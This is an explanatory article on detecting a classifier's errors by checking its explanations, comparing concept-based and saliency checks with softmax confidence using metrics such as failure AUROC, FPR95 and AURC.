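# Checking a neural network's explanation to decide which of its predictions to trust

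## What it means to check a prediction against its explanation

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label. Some labels are wrong, and in everyday use nobody knows the true ones, so users need another way to decide which predictions to doubt. Researchers call this task failure detection. One approach checks whether the network relied on the reasons that ought to support its label. If those reasons are missing, the system flags the prediction so that a person can review it.

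The usual example is a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen by hand so that every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, but the other two mislabelled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world. After the students saw explanations showing which parts of each picture had led to the label, only three trusted it, and the number who named snow as a possible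 cue rose from 12 to 25.

The sample is small, and the same students answered twice, so a second look may account for some of the change. More importantly, the students judged the classifier as a whole. They would have found it harder to pick out its two wrong labels from the explanations alone, because the classifier also relied on the background for the eight labels it got right.

### Confidence scores and confident errors

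Any check on explanations has to compete with a much cheaper signal that the classifier already supplies. For each class *c* the network computes a raw score *s(c)*, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(c) = exp(s(c)) / Σ exp(s(j)), where the sum runs over all classes *j*.

Suppose the raw scores are 4 for wolf, 2 for husky and 1 for fox. The probabilities are then about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the label is "wolf". The highest probability, here 84%, also serves as a confidence score, a number computed from the model's output and used to rank predictions by how likely they are to be right. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) gives the resulting rule in its simplest form, which is to keep a prediction if its score reaches a chosen threshold and flag it otherwise.

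The softmax probability is misleading if read as the chance that a prediction is correct. If the wolf score in the example rises from 4 to 6, the probability jumps from 84% to 98%, because the exponential function magnifies small differences between scores. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) found that a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, gave its wrong answers an average probability of 80%. A network trained on handwritten digits gave images of random noise an average probability of 91%. But the probability still ranked predictions well. On CIFAR-10, a randomly chosen correct prediction had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one about 93% of the time. The highest softmax probability has been the standard baseline ever since, and the literature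 review in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) concludes that more elaborate scores rarely beat it.

A model is overconfident when its average confidence exceeds its accuracy. Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, reported that this gap was growing even as networks made fewer mistakes. Overconfidence is still easy to find. The image classifier in *ShiftGuard* (2026) had a mean confidence of 98.1% on 1,000 images and got 92.4% of them right. But Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared older and newer image classifiers and found the newer ones underconfident on familiar data. For both generations, confidence rose relative to accuracy under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differs from its training data. By contrast, *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical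 VQA* (2026) covers three families of models that answer questions about medical images, and every model was overconfident, including the larger ones.

When flagging predictions, the order of the confidence scores matters more than their average level. If every score were ten points too high, the same predictions would still rank lowest, and a suitably higher threshold would catch them. The harmful errors are those ranked near the top. Spurious correlations, such as the one between wolves and snow, can put them there. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) summarises theoretical work explaining that networks pick up such cues because the usual training objective favours solutions that separate the classes by a wide margin, and an extra cue widens the margin even when it is not fully reliable. A broad snowfield then raises the wolf score whichever animal is standing there,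 so the network can label another animal a wolf with high confidence.

### What counts as an explanation

An explanation might show that the network relied on the snow, which the confidence score does not show. Explanations come in several forms, and the form determines what a check can compare.

The most common kind of explanation is feature attribution, which gives each part of the input (a word, a patch of an image, a column in a table) a number for its contribution to the prediction. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, hides random parts of the input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's weights are the attributions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which starts from the model's average prediction and divides the difference between that and the actual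 prediction among the features. SHAP averages each feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be revealed, because a feature's effect may depend on which others are already known.

For images, people usually draw attributions as a heatmap, called a saliency map. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes a method of the same name for networks built from image filters. The method measures how strongly each filter in the last filter layer affects a class's score, adds up the filters' responses using those measurements as weights, and keeps only the positive values. The result is a coarse map, 14 by 14 cells in a typical network of the time, of the regions that raised the class's score.

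A heatmap shows which parts of a picture supported the prediction, but not what the network found there. Concept-based explanations are meant to show that. A concept is a property that some classes share and others lack, such as stripes. To find this concept in a network, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim et al., 2017) runs photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs through the network, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations (the numbers that a layer of the network produces for each input). The classifier gives a direction in the layer's activations, and a new photograph whose activations lie far along that direction counts as striped.

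Other explanations point to similar training examples. For instance, a network may have labelled an animal a wolf because its activations for that animal resemble those for particular wolves in the training data. Language models can also give their reasons in words. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes free-text explanations, which justify an answer in ordinary sentences, from the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Written reasons are the easiest of these explanations to read and the only ones the model composes itself. The others come from measuring the model separately.

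### The check as a procedure

An explanation-conformity check runs on each new prediction as the model makes it. The name comes from *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2020). For example, a network might label a photograph "zebra", with a list of concepts as the explanation.

1. The network makes its prediction: zebra.
2. A set of detectors produces the explanation by reporting which of, say, ten concepts are present in the network's activations.
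3. The check compares this list with the concepts that a zebra should and should not have.
4. It turns the comparison into a score. If the detectors find hooves but no stripes, and also find paws, then eight of the ten entries agree and the score is 0.8.
5. It compares the score with a threshold fixed in advance, for example 0.9.
6. Since 0.8 falls short, it flags the prediction.

Raising the threshold flags more predictions, which lowers coverage, the share of predictions that the system keeps. The remaining predictions should be more accurate if the score carries any information about errors. Every step can run without a person, although in many earlier proposals a person made the comparison, for example by seeing that a heatmap highlighted snow and deciding that snow was a poor reason for the prediction.

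### Three things to compare an explanation with

The comparison in the third step can take quite different things as its reference, and the literature often runs them together.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. A typical test deletes the words that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes, as it should if the model relied on them. Plausibility is how convincing a person would find the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on measuring the two separately. They reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness because people who could already tell how the model reached its answer would not need an explanation.

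A typicality check tests whether the explanation for this "wolf" label resembles the explanations for the model's earlier "wolf" labels that turned out to be right. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, do something similar with activations instead of explanations. They store the activations of correctly classified training images and measure how far a new image's activations are from those stored for its predicted class.

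The snow classifier shows how much these can differ. Suppose it has correctly labelled many photographs of wolves in snow, and now labels three more photographs "wolf". In the last row of the table, a faulty explanation method produced a heatmap that highlights the animal's muzzle, which the classifier did not use.

| Photograph labelled "wolf" | Label | Explanation highlights | Faithfulness | Plausibility | Typicality |
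|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | right | snow | match | mismatch | match |
| Husky on snow | wrong | snow | match | mismatch | match |
| Wolf on snow | right | muzzle | mismatch | match | mismatch |

None of the three comparisons flags only the wrong label. The husky passes the faithfulness check because the network did use snow as its cue, and it passes the typicality check because snow had accompanied every earlier correct prediction. The plausibility check flags the husky, but it also flags the first wolf, which was labeled correctly. With the faulty heatmap, the faithfulness and typicality checks flag a correct prediction.

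Each of these combinations occurs in practice. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The network labelled several female doctors as nurses, and Grad-CAM showed that it was using faces and hairstyles. When they balanced the training pictures, accuracy on new pictures rose from 82% to 90%, which suggests that the heatmaps had been broadly faithful, including on the wrong answers. A correct answer can also come with an incomplete explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku solves sums such as 36 + 59. Internally it combined ordinary addition with a kind of lookup table for numbers "near 36" and "near 60". When researchers asked how it had reached the correct answer, it described carrying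 digits from column to column, as schoolchildren do.

How often an unfaithful explanation accompanies a correct answer depends on how faithfulness is defined. *GRACE* (2026) defines it as agreement with a supplied text, and found that 49.5% of the reasoning traces with at least one unfaithful step still ended in the correct answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), which uses a measure closer to Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, also reports no consistent link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers.

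Plausibility can also improve while the model barely changes. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained image classifiers on data that contained an artificial shortcut, and penalised explanations that strayed from the regions people had marked as relevant. Their measure of plausibility rose by as much as 14 percentage points on average, while accuracy rose by at most 1.6. A check that looked for human-approved reasons would have passed more of these classifiers' predictions, though the predictions had barely improved. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) raises the related worry that training language models on human feedback may favour explanations that people like over explanations that are true of the model.

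### When a mismatch points to an error

A check can work even when the explanations are not faithful. It strictly needs only that mismatches be more frequent among wrong predictions than among right ones. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. A reader learns nothing from these heatmaps about how the model works, but can catch every error by distrusting predictions with highlighted punctuation.

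Faithfulness matters in practice because it is the most obvious source of such a link. An explanation unconnected to the model's workings is unlikely to change when the model errs. Even good explanation methods only approximate the model, so some mismatches will come from a fault in the explanation rather than in the prediction. These mismatches are false alarms unless the method happens to fail on the same inputs as the model.

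The expected reasons used as a reference must also distinguish right predictions from wrong ones. A network can attend to the muzzle and ears, as a zoologist would, and still mistake a wolfish husky for a wolf. Comparing its explanation with the expected reasons will not flag this kind of error. Selvaraju and colleagues found such errors when they examined the mistakes of a well-known image network. Many predictions that seemed absurd had heatmaps that made them look reasonable, in some cases because the image itself was ambiguous.

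The mismatch must also provide information that the confidence score lacks, so that among predictions with the same confidence, those that fail the check are wrong more often than those that pass. In the *ShiftGuard* experiment, wrongly classified images lay farther from the centre of their predicted class than correctly classified ones, with average standardised distances of 0.714 and 0.558. But the distance ranked errors less well than confidence did, and combining the two made detection worse. Shin and Kim found a similar overlap with confidence when they compared ways of measuring how unusual an image's activations are. Measuring against the predicted class alone, instead of all the training data, improved the ranking of errors by 5.6 percentage points when they used the distance by itself. When they combined it with the confidence score, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points on standard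 images, though it remained important on some unusual ones.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) offers a general reason for such overlaps. If a model's confidence reflects only the signals that produced its answer, it gives no sign that a confident answer is wrong. This doesn't hold for all errors, since softmax probability ranks predictions well on CIFAR-10, but it does hold for confident ones. It also applies to an explanation that only restates the same signals. The snow classifier's heatmap accurately shows the cue that misled the classifier, but it serves as a warning only when someone applies the outside knowledge that snow in an image doesn't show that the animal is a wolf.

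How useful that warning is depends on where the classifier is used. In a region where every wolf stands on snow and no husky does, a check that flags snow as a bad reason will flag only correct "wolf" labels. If the same classifier is used where half the animals on snow are huskies, half of the flagged labels will be wrong.

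## How to test whether a check beats confidence

Whether a check seems to add anything to the confidence score depends on how researchers run the comparison, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a network makes 1,000 predictions and gets 100 of them wrong. A check on its explanations flags 100 predictions, of which 50 are errors. The 100 predictions with the lowest confidence scores include 52 errors, and 45 errors are in both sets. The system could also flag every prediction that either method flags, for a total of 140.

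| Rule | Predictions flagged | Errors caught | Accuracy of the predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the check | 100 | 50 | 94.4% |
| Lowest 100 confidence scores | 100 | 52 | 94.7% |
| Either of the two | 140 | 57 | 95.0% |
| Lowest 140 confidence scores | 140 | 60 | 95.3% |

### Accuracy of the predictions that pass

The weakest evaluation compares the accuracy of passing predictions with that of failing ones. In the example, 94.4% of the passing predictions are right, against 50% of the failing ones. The check carries information about errors, since its 100 flags catch 50 of them and 100 random flags would catch only about ten. But this comparison leaves out the confidence score, and a check that only restated that score would show a similar gap.

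A fairer test sets the confidence threshold so that both methods keep the same number of predictions. Flagging more predictions usually makes the rest more accurate, so a check that flags 300 could look better than a confidence threshold that flags 100, even if the check was worse at picking out errors. When both methods keep 90% of predictions, the kept predictions are 94.4% accurate with the check and 94.7% accurate with confidence.

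The example is too small to show which method is better at 90% coverage. The check alone catches five errors and confidence alone catches seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A larger test would show which is better at 90% coverage, but the order might reverse at 70%.

Comparing the two methods at matched coverage also doesn't show whether they find the same errors. Suppose the check caught 50 errors as before, but only 20 of them were among those the confidence score caught. Each method's accuracy at 90% coverage would be unchanged, yet together they would catch 82 errors while flagging at most 200 predictions. So a check that catches fewer errors than confidence can still be worth adding.

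### Measures of ranking

Ranking measures assess how a score orders all the predictions, whereas the two tests above depend on where the threshold lies. The most common ranking measure is failure AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 93% that Hendrycks and Gimpel reported for softmax probability on CIFAR-10 is a failure AUROC of 0.93.

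The check in the example returns only "pass" or "fail", so most predictions tie and its failure AUROC is 0.72. A confidence score also ranks predictions within the "pass" and "fail" groups, which gives it an advantage on AUROC that it doesn't have at matched coverage.

Failure AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use, whereas FPR95 covers just one. FPR95 is the share of wrong predictions the system accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of correct ones. Lower is better, and the confidence score in the example has an FPR95 of about 50%. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) used a threshold that accepts 80% of correct predictions, because they considered rejecting the other 20% a reasonable rate of false alarms.

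These measures can rank methods differently. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of detecting errors made by CLIP, a model that labels a picture with the class name or caption that matches it best. Across 13 image datasets, a method called Rel-U had a slightly worse average failure AUROC than CLIP's own confidence score (0.807 against 0.818) but a slightly better FPR95 (68.6% against 70.6%).

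The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, summarizes the error rate among accepted predictions as coverage grows. To compute it, researchers sort the predictions from the highest score to the lowest, work out the error rate among the first one, the first two and so on, and average these rates. For five predictions in the order right, right, wrong, right, wrong, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and the AURC is about 0.20. A perfect ordering would put both errors last and give 0.13.

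Even a perfect score has an AURC above zero if the model makes mistakes, so AURC depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the ranking. Bernhardt and colleagues avoid it because a more accurate model can have a lower AURC even if its score is no better at separating errors from correct predictions. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, favour it because users care how many errors get through, whether the model avoided the others or the score caught them. AURC is better for comparing whole systems, and failure AUROC is better for judging a score by itself. The choice between them matters less for a check added to an existing model, because the check doesn't change the model's accuracy.

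### Calibration and ranking

A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracy in bin *m* − average confidence in bin *m*|,

where *nₘ* is the number of predictions in bin *m* and *n* is the total.

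Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two models to show that calibration has little to do with finding errors. Both models gave the same labels to 10,000 inputs. For each input, the chance *p* of a correct label was a random number between 0 and 1. The first model's confidence was *p*, and the second's was 0.9 + 0.1*p*. The second model was never less than 90% confident, although half its labels were wrong. Its calibration error was 0.45, compared with 0.02 for the first. Yet both had a failure AUROC of 0.82, because they ranked the predictions in the same order.

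Temperature scaling, a popular way to calibrate a network, divides all its raw class scores by a constant before the softmax. With more than two classes, this can change the highest probability for one input more than for another, so the two inputs may switch places when ranked by that probability. Bernhardt and colleagues' claim that temperature scaling cannot affect failure detection is therefore strictly true only with two classes.

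### Added value over confidence

The most direct way to test whether a check adds information is to combine it with the confidence score and compare the result with confidence alone. In the example, the check adds nothing, because flagging a prediction when either method flags it catches 57 errors, while flagging the 140 least confident predictions catches 60.

A higher error rate among the accepted predictions that the check flags doesn't show that the check beats confidence, because the accepted predictions also differ in confidence. The confidence threshold accepts 900 predictions, and the check flags 40 of them. Five of those 40 (12.5%) are wrong, compared with 5.0% of the other 860. But the 40 least confident of the 900 contain eight errors (20%), so a reviewer with time for 40 more cases should look at those instead.

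Flagging every prediction that either method flags is a crude way to combine them. The 60 predictions that both methods flag contain 45 errors. If the 60 least confident predictions contain fewer than 45 errors, a team with time to review only 60 cases would catch more errors by reviewing the ones both methods flag.

Researchers can fit a formula that weighs the scores instead of choosing such a rule by hand. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, fitted two formulas to estimate the chance that a decision was right. The first used two signals: how far the model's score lay from its decision threshold, and how much its output changed when they mirrored the image. The second added a measure of how strongly the saliency map concentrated on the chest. They fitted both formulas on the same half of the test patients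 at one hospital and compared their failure AUROC on other patients. The formulas differ only in the saliency measure, so the difference in AUROC is the value it adds.

They also recomputed the difference on 1,000 random resamples of the patients to get a confidence interval. The interval is especially useful when the added value is close to zero, because its upper end shows how large a gain is still consistent with the data. A result near zero applies only to the measure they tested, and another way of summarising the same saliency maps might do better.

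### Removing only the explanation

Some error detectors use many signals, such as the length of a question, the model's activations and an explanation. If such a detector beats confidence, any of the signals might be responsible. An ablation tests the explanation's contribution by retraining the detector using only the other signals and measuring how much worse it gets. Researchers have tested feature attributions this way.

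Lafon and colleagues' ablations of ViLU, their detector for CLIP's errors, show why the overall gain over confidence can mislead. ViLU does not use explanations. It learns from the image, the label CLIP chose and a summary of all the candidate labels. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, its failure AUROC was 0.895, against 0.808 for confidence. Without the summary it still reached 0.888, so the summary accounted for little of the gain. On CC12M, a collection of captioned web images, removing the summary cut the AUROC from 0.952 to 0.889, almost the same as the 0.888 for confidence.

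An ablation measures what a signal adds to the others in the detector. If two signals carry the same information, removing either one barely hurts the detector's performance, even when each is useful by itself. So a small drop means the detector can do without the explanation, but the explanation may still be informative.

### Applying a fixed rule to new data

A detector may pass all these tests on data similar to the data used to build it and still fail on other data. A transfer test fixes the signals, their weights and the threshold before applying them to data from another source. This is the closest of the six designs to everyday use, where nobody has the true labels needed to adjust the detector.

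A rule may fail to transfer because the explanation is uninformative in the new setting, or because it is still informative but the old weights are wrong. Chapagai and colleagues ran into the second problem when the link between saliency and correctness reversed at another hospital. Refitting the weights on labelled data from the new source can show which problem is present, but a user without labels cannot do this. The threshold can also fail even if the rule still ranks predictions well. If confidence is generally lower on new data, a threshold that once flagged 10% of predictions may flag 30%.

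### Three unfair comparisons

Even a strong design can give the wrong answer if it doesn't compare the check and the confidence score fairly. For example, a method may change the predictions as well as the score. The attribute-based method of Nguyen and colleagues chooses its own labels. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, one version was right 66.5% of the time, compared with 58.4% for CLIP's ordinary labels. The scores for the two systems were therefore tested on different sets of errors.

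Comparing failure AUROCs measured on different predictions can make a worse system look better. Suppose a model is right 900 times out of 1,000 and its failure AUROC is 0.80. A new method turns 100 randomly chosen correct predictions into errors and gives them the lowest scores. Half of the errors now score below every correct prediction, so the failure AUROC rises to 0.90, while accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. Running the check and the confidence score on the same predictions avoids this problem.

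A weak baseline can also make a check look better than it is. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that some earlier studies used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, for the network with the new score but not for the one with the softmax baseline. The comparison then mixed the effect of the training method with that of the score. Jaeger and colleagues warn about rounding errors. A computer working at limited precision may store 0.99999999 as exactly 1, which erases the order of the most confident predictions.

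Tuning can also matter. Lafon and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut the FPR95 of CLIP's confidence score from 68.7% to 55.7% on Caltech101, a collection of object photographs. Comparing a new method only with the unscaled score would have overstated its advantage by 13 points. The average improvement across all 13 collections was only about one point, so the effect of tuning is hard to predict.

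The last problem is that many detectors learn from labelled examples of the model's right and wrong answers, while a confidence score needs no labels beyond those used to train the model. When Lafon and colleagues trained ViLU on labelled images from each collection, its average FPR95 was 29.9%, 40.7 points lower than that of confidence. A simpler detector that used only the image and learned from the same labels reached 57.4%, so ViLU's lead in this fairer comparison was 27.5 points.

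ViLU's lead over confidence nearly disappeared when it was trained without labels from the target collections. Lafon and colleagues trained it on CC12M and applied it unchanged to 12 of the collections, where its average FPR95 was 68.6%, against 70.5% for confidence. They write that it beat confidence on all 12, but their figures show it ahead on eight. The image-only detector did far worse than confidence, at 89.1%. Such detectors evidently learn much that is specific to their training data.

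### How hard the baseline is to beat

Six years after Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the softmax baseline, Bernhardt and colleagues compared it with eight other confidence scores on six medical image datasets, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. Some of the other scores averaged the outputs of several networks or of repeated runs of one network. Others measured distances between activations or used a second network trained to estimate confidence. None consistently beat the softmax probability. Bernhardt and colleagues repeated the tests on two other network designs for the methods that needed less computation, and found the same result.

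Averaging several networks improved accuracy on every dataset, but it didn't consistently improve the detection of the remaining errors. A score based on distances to training examples worked well on some datasets but did clearly worse than softmax on two, where the network's activations separated the classes less cleanly. A check that compares a new case with earlier ones may have the same problem.

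These tests used data similar to the training data. Jaeger and colleagues also tested several kinds of distribution shift, and again no method beat the highest softmax probability across them, though other scores could do better on images from classes the network had never learned. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) studied four biomedical tasks under a range of shifts and found no score that reliably prevented silent failures (errors that come without a warning).

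Steinmetz and colleagues ran another biomedical benchmark in 2026. Chapagai and colleagues cite it as more evidence that no score consistently beats simple baselines. Its software, *FailCatcher*, includes one method close to an explanation check. The method measures how far a new image's activations are from those of known images, using SHAP values to give more weight to the activations that matter most.

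A strong confidence baseline can still miss many errors. Bernhardt and colleagues found failure AUROCs above 0.75 on every dataset, but on most of them a large share of errors still got through when the system accepted 80% of correct predictions. Confidence also tends to be worse at detecting errors when the model is less accurate. Lafon and colleagues found that CLIP correctly labelled only 35.8% of the satellite images in EuroSAT, and its confidence score had a failure AUROC of 0.641 there, compared with 0.899 on CIFAR-10. A check has more room to improve on confidence with images like those in EuroSAT.

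## Checking for concepts that classes share

Nanda and colleagues derive concepts from the class labels, train detectors for them, and compare what the detectors find with each new prediction. They wanted a check that doesn't require anyone to collect photographs of striped things or decide that stripes are a good reason for the label "zebra". When their check and a confidence score each kept the same share of predictions, the kept predictions were almost equally accurate.

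### One concept for each pair of classes

Cats and dogs both have paws, while zebras have hooves and stripes. A program can define such concepts without any description of stripes or paws, by listing the classes that have each one. There could be one concept for every possible group of classes, but the number of groups grows very fast, from seven for three classes to about 10³⁰ for 100 classes.

Nanda and colleagues therefore used only pairs in their main experiments. With *K* classes there are *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, and each class belongs to *K* − 1 of them. Ten classes give 45 concepts, nine for each class. Cat, dog and zebra give three:

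| Concept | Cat | Dog | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat/dog | present | present | absent |
| Cat/zebra | present | absent | present |
| Dog/zebra | absent | present | present |

The cat/dog concept stands for whatever cats and dogs share and zebras lack. This may be paws, the absence of stripes, or some mixture of features that nobody could name. It is hard to think of a shared feature for other pairs, such as dog/airplane in CIFAR-10 or trouser/sandal in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes and shoes in ten classes. Nanda and colleagues suggest dropping concepts that the detectors learn poorly, but their main results on these two collections use all 45 pairs.

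### Detecting the concepts and comparing them

The method starts with a network that already assigns classes. Its last layer, the class layer, turns the activations of the layer below into a raw score for each class. Nanda and colleagues added a second layer beside it that takes the same activations as input and has one output for each concept. They trained only the new layer.

The concepts require no extra labeling because their training labels follow from the class labels. Every training photograph labeled "cat" counts as having the cat/dog and cat/zebra concepts and lacking dog/zebra. The new layer turns each of its raw outputs *z* into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), and a concept counts as present if its number is above 0.5. Unlike softmax probabilities, these numbers don't have to add up to one.

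As in the earlier zebra example, a prediction passes if the share of concepts that agree with its label reaches a threshold *t*. A concept that the class should lack counts as agreeing when the detectors don't find it. Suppose the class layer has labelled a photograph "zebra" and *t* is 1.

| Concepts the detectors find | Agreement with "zebra" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cat/zebra and dog/zebra | 3 of 3 | pass |
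| Cat/zebra only | 2 of 3 | flag |
| None | 1 of 3 | flag |
| Cat/dog and cat/zebra | 1 of 3 | flag |

In the last row, the detectors have found exactly the concepts that a cat should have.

As expected, fewer predictions passed at higher thresholds, and those that passed were more accurate. Nanda and colleagues chose thresholds that would let a reasonably large number through. They used 0.98 for CIFAR-100 and 1 for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, where a single disagreement among 45 concepts is enough to flag a prediction.

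### How many errors the check caught

The networks labelled 88.8% of the test images correctly on CIFAR-10, 92.5% on Fashion-MNIST and 59.4% on CIFAR-100. On all three collections, the predictions that passed were much more accurate than those that failed.

| Images | Predictions that pass | Their accuracy | Predictions that fail | Their accuracy | Errors caught | Correct predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
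| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 93% | 9% | 48% | 42% | 5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70% | 99% | 30% | 77% | 91% | 25% |
| CIFAR-100 | 84% | 65% | 16% | 30% | 28% | 8% |

The last two columns follow from the others. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the check flagged about 900, and the network had misclassified 52% of those, or 468. It had also misclassified 7% of the 9,100 that passed, or 637. The check therefore caught 468 of 1,105 errors, or 42%, and also flagged 432 correct predictions. These figures are approximate because the published ones are rounded. Rounding matters most for Fashion-MNIST, where the share of errors caught could be between about 86% and 95%.

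The check caught the largest share of errors on Fashion-MNIST, 91%, but it flagged 30% of all predictions to do so, and three quarters of the flagged predictions were right. Flagging the same number of predictions at random would have caught 9% of the errors on CIFAR-10, 30% on Fashion-MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-100. Compared with random flagging, the check did best on CIFAR-10, where it caught nearly five times as many errors, and worst on CIFAR-100, where it caught less than twice as many.

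A threshold of 1 makes false alarms likely because a single mismatch among many detectors is enough to flag a prediction. If each of 45 detectors matched the class label 99.2% of the time, and their mismatches were unrelated, 30% of predictions would still have at least one mismatch. The detectors' mistakes are in fact related (see the comparison with output codes below), but even quite accurate detectors can produce many flags under this rule.

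The threshold for CIFAR-100 may have caused the opposite problem. A hundred classes make 4,950 pairs, and each class should have 99 of the concepts and lack the other 4,851. If the detectors find no concepts in an image, they still agree with any label on 4,851 of the 4,950 concepts, which is exactly 98%, so the prediction passes without any detected concept to support it. It is unclear whether this happened in the experiment, because the paper reports 4,095 concepts, and with that total the agreement would be 97.6% and the prediction would fail. In either case, agreement on thousands of absent concepts makes up most of the score. A rule that counted only the 99 expected concepts would give an empty result a score of zero.

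On CIFAR-10, users also cannot make the check stricter to get accuracy above 93%, because the threshold is already at its maximum, where coverage is 91%. Nanda and colleagues tried concepts for groups of three classes, which gave 120 concepts. The check then flagged 11% of predictions, and the ones it kept were 94% accurate. It caught about half the errors instead of 42%, but any method that flagged more predictions would get part of that gain.

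### The comparison with confidence

As a baseline, Nanda and colleagues used the highest softmax probability after temperature scaling. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* popularised this way of bringing a network's confidence into line with its accuracy. The constant that divides the raw class scores is the temperature, *T*, which is always positive:

p(c) = exp(s(c)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T).

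In the earlier example with the wolf, husky and fox, a temperature of 2 lowers the highest probability from 84% to 63%. The label is still "wolf", because dividing the scores by a positive number keeps them in the same order. A temperature above 1 makes the network less confident, and a very high one makes all the classes almost equally likely.

Developers choose *T* using labelled images that the network did not see in training. They take the value that minimises the average of −log p(true class), which penalises the network heavily for giving the true class a low probability. On CIFAR-100, fitting *T* cut the expected calibration error of one 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) describe temperature scaling as still the most popular method for calibrating classifiers, and prove that it is the only linear rescaling of the scores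 that never changes a predicted label. They also point out that if the network makes no mistakes on a small set of labelled images, the fit drives the temperature towards zero, making the network more overconfident.

Calibration matters little for the comparison with the check, though, because Nanda and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that both methods kept the same share of predictions. Temperature scaling therefore changed which predictions were flagged only where it changed the order of their scores. For example, an image with raw scores of 4, 2 and −6 has a top probability of 88%, and one with scores of 4, 1.2 and 1.2 has 89%. At a temperature of 2 these become 73% and 67%, so the second image now ranks lower because both of its other classes have fairly high scores.

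When the two methods kept the same share of predictions, the accuracy of those predictions was very similar, and this held across a range of thresholds. This matters more than the gap between passing and failing predictions, which the paper's abstract emphasises. On CIFAR-10, keeping only the predictions that passed raised accuracy from 89% to 93%, but a user could have got about the same improvement without concepts or an extra layer by flagging the 9% of predictions with the lowest confidence.

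The check and the confidence score may still have caught different errors, but Nanda and colleagues did not combine them or count the errors that both caught. On CIFAR-10, each method caught roughly 468 of the 1,105 errors. Together, they would have flagged at most 1,800 predictions and caught between roughly 468 errors, if both caught the same ones, and 936 (85%), if they had none in common. The experiment gives good reason to think that the check alone is no better than confidence, but it doesn't measure how many more errors would be caught by adding the check to confidence.

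### Why the two methods perform alike

The overlap is probably large, because the check uses little new information. Its concept labels come from the class labels, so knowing that a training image shows a cat is enough to list all its concepts, and the concepts are enough to identify it as a cat. The concept layer also takes the same activations as input as the class layer does, and the network learned to produce those activations by learning the classes. The concept layer is in effect a second classifier, and the check tests whether it agrees with the first.

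This check can work almost like a confidence threshold. Suppose both layers estimate their probabilities perfectly. The output for cat/dog is then the probability that the image shows a cat plus the probability that it shows a dog. If the class probabilities are 60% for cat, 30% for dog and 10% for zebra, the outputs are 90% for cat/dog, 70% for cat/zebra and 40% for dog/zebra. Only the first two exceed 50%, which is the pattern for a cat, so the label "cat" passes.

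Now suppose the class probabilities are 45%, 40% and 15%. The output for dog/zebra rises to 55%, so the detectors report all three concepts and the check flags the label. With three classes and a threshold of 1, a prediction passes exactly when its probability is above 50%. With ten classes, the same is true except that some predictions between about 44% and 50% also pass, when the remaining probability is spread fairly evenly over the other classes. With perfect detectors, the check would therefore add almost no information beyond whether the confidence score is above 50%.

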